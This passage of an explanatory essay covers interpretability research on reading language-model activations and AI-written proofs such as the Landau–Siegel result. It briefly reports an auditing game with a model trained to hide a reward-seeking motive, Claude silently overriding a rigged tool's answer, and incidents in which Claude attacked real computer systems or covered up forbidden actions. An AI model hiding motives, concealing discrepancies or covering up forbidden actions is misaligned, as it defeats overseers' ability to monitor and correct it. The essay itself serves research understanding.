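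A model's beliefs can't be checked directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure changed when the beliefs should have changed. They rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Signs of awareness of being tested became less common or stayed the same in all 11 tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also steered the model towards or away from its representation of being tested, and the measure rose or fell as expected.

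The percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any one token showed awareness of being tested. If such descriptions were scattered at random, 26% of responses would count even if only 0.6% of descriptions showed awareness. The percentages can therefore be used to compare tests, but they don't measure how confident the model is that it is being tested. The method also missed suspicions the model openly wrote down in the blackmail test, because few of the 50 tokens fell near them and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention them. Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations also counted, and both were about designing tests.

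### False statements that help to rebuild an activation

A false statement in a description can still help the reconstructor. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The name is wrong, but it points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so the rebuilt activations may be closer to the originals than they would be without it.

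Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one statement at a time. Deleting true statements increased the rebuilding error the most, and deleting false statements related to the passage increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Training on the rebuilding error can therefore reward a false statement on the right subject. These differences held on average, but for a single description they were too noisy to show which statements were true.

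The verbaliser often made false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training even as the score improved. In the carrot example, it quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. Its claims about the general theme were more often correct than the names and quotations it gave. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

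Anyone can check statements about a passage against its text, but not statements about what the model was thinking, so the two kinds may have different error rates. The researchers therefore looked for other evidence in their case studies. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message, and descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated a foreign-language question into English but left the answer in the original language.

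In another case, the researchers asked Opus to do a sum with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed the tool's result. The graph took longer to make and interpret, but it traced influences that the descriptions could only suggest.

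The autoencoder also helped with an auditing game, in which one model investigates another that researchers have trained to hide a motive. The target behaved oddly in dozens of ways, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, because it had learned that these behaviours supposedly earned higher scores from the system rating its answers. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data found this motive 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the target, so its own weights may have contained information about the motive. Descriptions that drew on this information would still help an auditor, but they would not come only from the target's activations.

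### Asking an activation a question

Other researchers have trained models, which they call activation oracles, to answer questions about a network's activations, such as what language a text is in or whether the network suspects it is being tested. Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. For example, the researchers can instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record its activations, and train the oracle to predict the topic from them. A user can ask an oracle about a specific topic, which a natural language autoencoder may never mention.

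But a question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can answer yes based on the wording alone. The autoencoder's repeated mentions of Russian were better evidence because they were unprompted. Ericsson and Simon had the same worry about questions put to people. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an unrelated explanation about making a brand name memorable.

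The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 in its study of a global workspace in Claude, produces single words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each activation at one point in a network would change each number at a later point. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed table for each layer, which converts that layer's activations into scores for words (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). If someone asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens might list "spider" in a middle layer, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

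Using a fixed table avoids the risk that a language model will invent an explanation, but the table's average includes positions with very noisy values. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the lens by sorting the activations into groups, calculating a table for each, and learning how much weight to give each group, which in practice mostly meant discarding the bad ones. Their version more reliably found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

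### Predicting what would change a model's behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tested three of these tools using CHIVE, their system for finding the causes of strange behaviour by editing prompts. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked Opus to estimate the probability that a particular edit to the prompt would change the other model's behaviour. In some trials, Opus could consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle up to five times.

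None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two models under study, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

The tools did affect the predictions. When a function's inputs had the misleading names max and min, the natural language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped Opus see that the names had caused the error. But in other cases the tools missed the cause or pointed to a wrong one, which cancelled out the gains.

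The tools' descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one had caused the other. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, the descriptions cover mostly content, not process. A description that mentions both a rabbit and a rhyme does not establish that one led to the other, so the researchers who studied the couplet had to change the activations to find out.

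Karvonen and colleagues did not let Opus make such changes, because it could then have nearly run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The study therefore did not test steering or activation patching. In their post about the study, they add that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, while Anthropic mainly uses these tools to investigate things like attempts to fool a grader. Despite these limits, they conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive evidence".

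Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, writes in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* that he had thought the tools might help here but had higher hopes for them elsewhere. Anyone who can edit a prompt can answer CHIVE's questions directly. It is much harder to find out whether a model refrained from serious harm only because it recognised a test, since it is difficult to construct a convincing situation in which a model could kill someone. Reading activations may be more useful in such cases, but there are also fewer ways to check whether the reading is correct.

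### Whether to aim for a full explanation

Some researchers once hoped to take a network apart and describe how every part contributes to its behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from this goal to practical safety problems. They planned to choose tasks with measurable results and try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its chain of thought. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda, who leads the team, considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

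One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by starting from a practical goal. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a reason for some researchers to keep working without a practical goal, but it does not show that a full account of a network is achievable.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was working better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team also needs the tools to investigate incidents in which Claude attacked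 real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons too soon. The usual theory, called superposition, is that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. A famous example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

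Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Jobs that seem unrelated often turn out to be connected. For example, one neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Cammarata calls the percentages rough because they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

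Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron that is active for both a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

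*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical responses to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Both Cammarata's estimate and Hilton's could be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is different from knowing how the neurons work together. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons have concise descriptions and that most of them matter little at any given moment. In one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer made its predictions 2.9% worse. In a 40-layer network, that would still leave 12,800 neurons for every token.

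inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token grew about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

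Correct labels for every neuron would therefore still leave unexplained how thousands of neurons combine in a particular case. The chess networks presented the same difficulty, because the move depended on the relative strengths of many partial rules. CHIVE could show whether the labels help with this. If they do, an agent that can read the neurons should predict the effect of an edit better than one that reads only the conversation.

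## AI-written proofs and how their ideas were found, 2026

Mathematicians can judge a proof written by a neural network without interpreting the network. In the strictest sense, a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) traces this definition to David Hilbert. A program such as Lean can check the list line by line, but someone still has to confirm that the last statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The result is then established, even if nobody knows why it is true or how the network found it.

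The equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 proves that 8,051 is not prime, and anyone can check it. An explanation might add that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares always splits into two factors, here 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. But someone who found 83 by trying one prime after another could notice the squares later and give the same explanation. It would be correct and would help people factor other numbers, but it would not describe how that person found the answer.

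### The Landau–Siegel proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. One of the papers, nine pages long, proves that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist.

These zeros concern rules that sort prime numbers into two groups. One rule puts 5, 13 and 17 in a "plus" group because they leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and 3, 7 and 11 in a "minus" group because they leave 3. In the long run, each group gets half of the primes. Every such rule has a number q, here 4, and an L-function, which encodes how the rule sorts the primes. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a number just below 1 at which this function equals zero. If one existed, most of the primes up to a large power of q would be in the minus group. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the number theorist Andrew Granville and others had spent decades trying to rule this out.

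The theorem states that there is a positive constant c such that every zero β between 0 and 1 satisfies

(1 − β) × log q ≥ c

OpenAI's paper gives no value for c. Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, worked out that 0.003 is small enough. If q is a million, its natural logarithm is about 13.8, so no zero can lie within 0.0002 of 1.

As Banks explains it, the proof supposes that there is a zero very close to 1 and derives a contradiction. It uses numbers of the form

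θ = n₁ + n₂√d + n₃√2 + n₄√(2d)

where d depends on the sorting rule and the n's are whole numbers. If an odd prime p is in the minus group, raising θ to the power p has the same effect, apart from a multiple of p, as reversing the sign of √d and sometimes of √2 as well. A simpler case shows the pattern. Cubing 1 + √2 gives 7 + 5√2, which differs from 1 − √2 by 6 + 6√2, a multiple of 3.

The proof arranges products of powers of such numbers in a large square table and combines all the entries into one nonzero whole number. The sign reversals make this number divisible by high powers of the primes in the minus group. If nearly all primes are in that group, the product of these powers is very large. But the table's entries are limited in size, which also limits the size of the whole number. Apart from smaller terms, the logarithm of its size is at most 13/16 of the logarithm of the required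 divisor. A nonzero whole number cannot be divisible by something larger than itself, so the supposed zero does not exist.

The original problem doesn't involve √2, but Banks's account explains its purpose. Each θ has four whole-number coordinates, while the table uses only three versions of it: θ itself and two with reversed signs. This mismatch pushes the size limit below 1. With √d alone, there would be two coordinates and two versions, and the argument would gain nothing. This is a good reason to introduce √2, but it doesn't explain how the model thought of it.

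### Three pages by November

Banks found the original "terse" and wrote out every step in 19 pages, dated 11 October. Anthropic's Claude helped with a first draft, which Banks checked and rewrote line by line. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found a different formulation in conversations with OpenAI's Astra model. The mathematician Terence Tao called it "particularly elegant", and Green wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Jacob Pescador, Roelof van Dijk and Kevin Barreto then used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to rework Green's version. By early November Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, had a three-page proof. Barreto had been trying to use more elementary tools, which made the proof shorter.

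In *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026), Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales replaced the central step with an argument from the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. The pigeons are polynomials in the three versions of θ, and the holes are the patterns of remainders that their values can leave. Having many primes in the minus group reduces the number of possible patterns, so two polynomials must share one. Subtracting one from the other gives a polynomial whose values are all divisible by a number too big to divide them unless they are zero, so they must all be zero. This contradicts a theorem David Masser published in 1981, by which a polynomial that is zero at all these points must have at least twice the degree of this one.

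Kerr told Quanta Magazine, "I generally won't read AI papers directly." Kerr first asks a model to explain the new ideas or the "big picture", then tries to fill in the details and asks more questions when stuck. Kerr compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper.

A human author might also remember searching for the proof. The Landau–Siegel proof came from an internal model that OpenAI had not yet released. Green consulted Astra, and Banks used another company's model. Those two models had to work from the finished proof, so their explanations could not have been memories of how the idea arose.

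Filling in the details of an explanation tests it more than finding it convincing does. If a model had left out the main idea, Kerr would have struggled to rebuild the argument, let alone replace its central step. However, ChatGPT also helped with Kerr's mathematics. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026), another version, notes that two AI models produced both the mathematics and the text of Pescador's version. A shorter proof is therefore not enough to show that a person understands it.

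*An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposed using AI to compare the versions of the Landau–Siegel proof. Gauss knew of nine values of d, the largest being 163, for which numbers built from √−d factor into primes in only one way. Each version of the proof should yield an upper limit on any tenth value, which AI would calculate. Kurt Heegner proved in 1952 that there is no tenth value, so the limits would mainly show which arrangement of the argument is strongest and perhaps why.

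Models do not always explain mathematics well. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) complains that they spend paragraphs on elementary details and put the key point in a phrase that is easy to miss. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say that OpenAI's papers can be hard to follow and can lack citations, and they invite mathematicians to rewrite them. Models may explain mathematics better when a mathematician keeps asking them questions than when they write a paper unaided.

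### Whether a proof has to be understood

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof consists of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that four separate machine checks had found no errors by the next day. Rubinstein also wrote a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Mathematicians had a complete proof but were still looking for the idea behind it.

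De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof people cannot grasp falls short of what mathematicians want. A reader who follows an ordinary proof has a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Both writers say this requires a proof that people can grasp and share. They accept that a machine can check a formal proof that no one understands, but think mathematicians may need a new ideal of proof that includes understanding.

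Idrissi replies to such views that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if its proof gives little insight, but that the work isn't finished until someone sees why it is true. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that he looks forward to learning about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians "collectively come to understand it".

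The October results support this optimism. OpenAI also released a 199-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Within two weeks, number theorists understood enough of it for one of them, Alexander Dunn, to call it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A shortened version was ready for checking by 25 November. But the Landau–Siegel proof was originally only nine pages long and used a familiar type of argument, so its quick simplification is weak evidence about a proof of 17 million lines. De Toffoli and Duede could also accept that understanding may come later and say that mathematicians will not have the kind of proof they want until then.

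Stan Letovsky, who in the 1980s studied how programmers understand code, suggests treating an obscure proof like an obscure program. Letovsky's software looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each with a short reference to a library. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) proposes searching in the same way through equivalent versions of a proof for one that is shorter, given the concepts mathematicians already have. Kerr's proof fits this description because it replaces part of OpenAI's argument with a reference to Masser's theorem. Length is an imperfect measure, though, since Banks made the argument easier to follow by doubling its length. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria and that comprehensibility may differ from insight.

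Huiberts (2026) writes in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps needed new ideas. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to reward a good "motivated explanation" as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every 2027 submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. The video can show whether the author understands the result, but it may not show whether they discovered the main idea or learned it from a model.

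### What the laboratories released about the search

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company published ten summaries of the model's reasoning with the October results, along with estimates of computing power and the number of problems attempted. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

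Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) say in *On mass-produced math* that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. It therefore failed on roughly 3,600, but the count does not show what it tried. They add that OpenAI released its prompts for only ten results, and they object to OpenAI calling the compressed summaries "reasoning traces".

OpenAI's announcement neither names the ten results nor describes the search behind the Landau–Siegel proof. The quasi-Riemann proof, dated one day earlier, already implies that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, so it is unclear whether the model was looking for a shorter proof of a known result. The full record might show this, and whether the model reached √2 by trial and error or by analogy with an older proof.

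Willison (2026) reports that, for ten results in August, OpenAI released a document in which a model "reconstructs how the proof came together". The model wrote this account afterwards, from written reasoning traces and not from memory. The account may be accurate, but because OpenAI did not publish the traces, outsiders cannot tell which detours it omitted or whether it made the search look more orderly than it was.

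In an account accompanying the Riemann proof, Alpöge, a participant, describes having the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, then guiding Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. The argument is based on one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, but a key ingredient of Stepanov's method is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, which would have √X links for a sum of length X. Alpöge nevertheless suggests that there was no obvious alternative.

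Alpöge wrote this account less than a week after the discovery, whereas Poincaré waited almost thirty years to write his. Alpöge's account is good evidence of who suggested what. But he could see Claude's suggestion and not what led to it, and the remark about √X is a later justification.

Anthropic had earlier described a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that the company asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude soon gave up and turned to a related question, the minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that lie where the hypothesis predicts. It raised the proven minimum from 41.6% to 67.2%. The article shows that Claude reached this result after changing its goal, which readers could not learn from the proof alone, but it doesn't explain how Claude found the improvement.

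Laboratories can release complete reasoning traces. OpenAI shared 29 from an older model, o3-mini-high, for Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores*, and fourteen mathematicians analysed them. Complete traces would show the order in which a model wrote down its ideas and which ones it abandoned. They could still omit what caused an idea, just as models' written reasoning often omits a hint that changed their answer.

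Astra and Claude helped mathematicians understand the Landau–Siegel proof without having found it, so explaining a proof and reporting how it was discovered are separate abilities. A model that explains its own proof equally well may know no more about how it found the idea than Astra and Claude did. A laboratory could test the model's report of its discovery by repeating the search, which nobody could do with Poincaré's omnibus trip. Suppose a summary credits an older paper that the model read during its search. The laboratory could restart the model many times from just before it read the paper, with and without access to it. If the model found the proof equally often either way, the paper was probably less important than the summary suggests.
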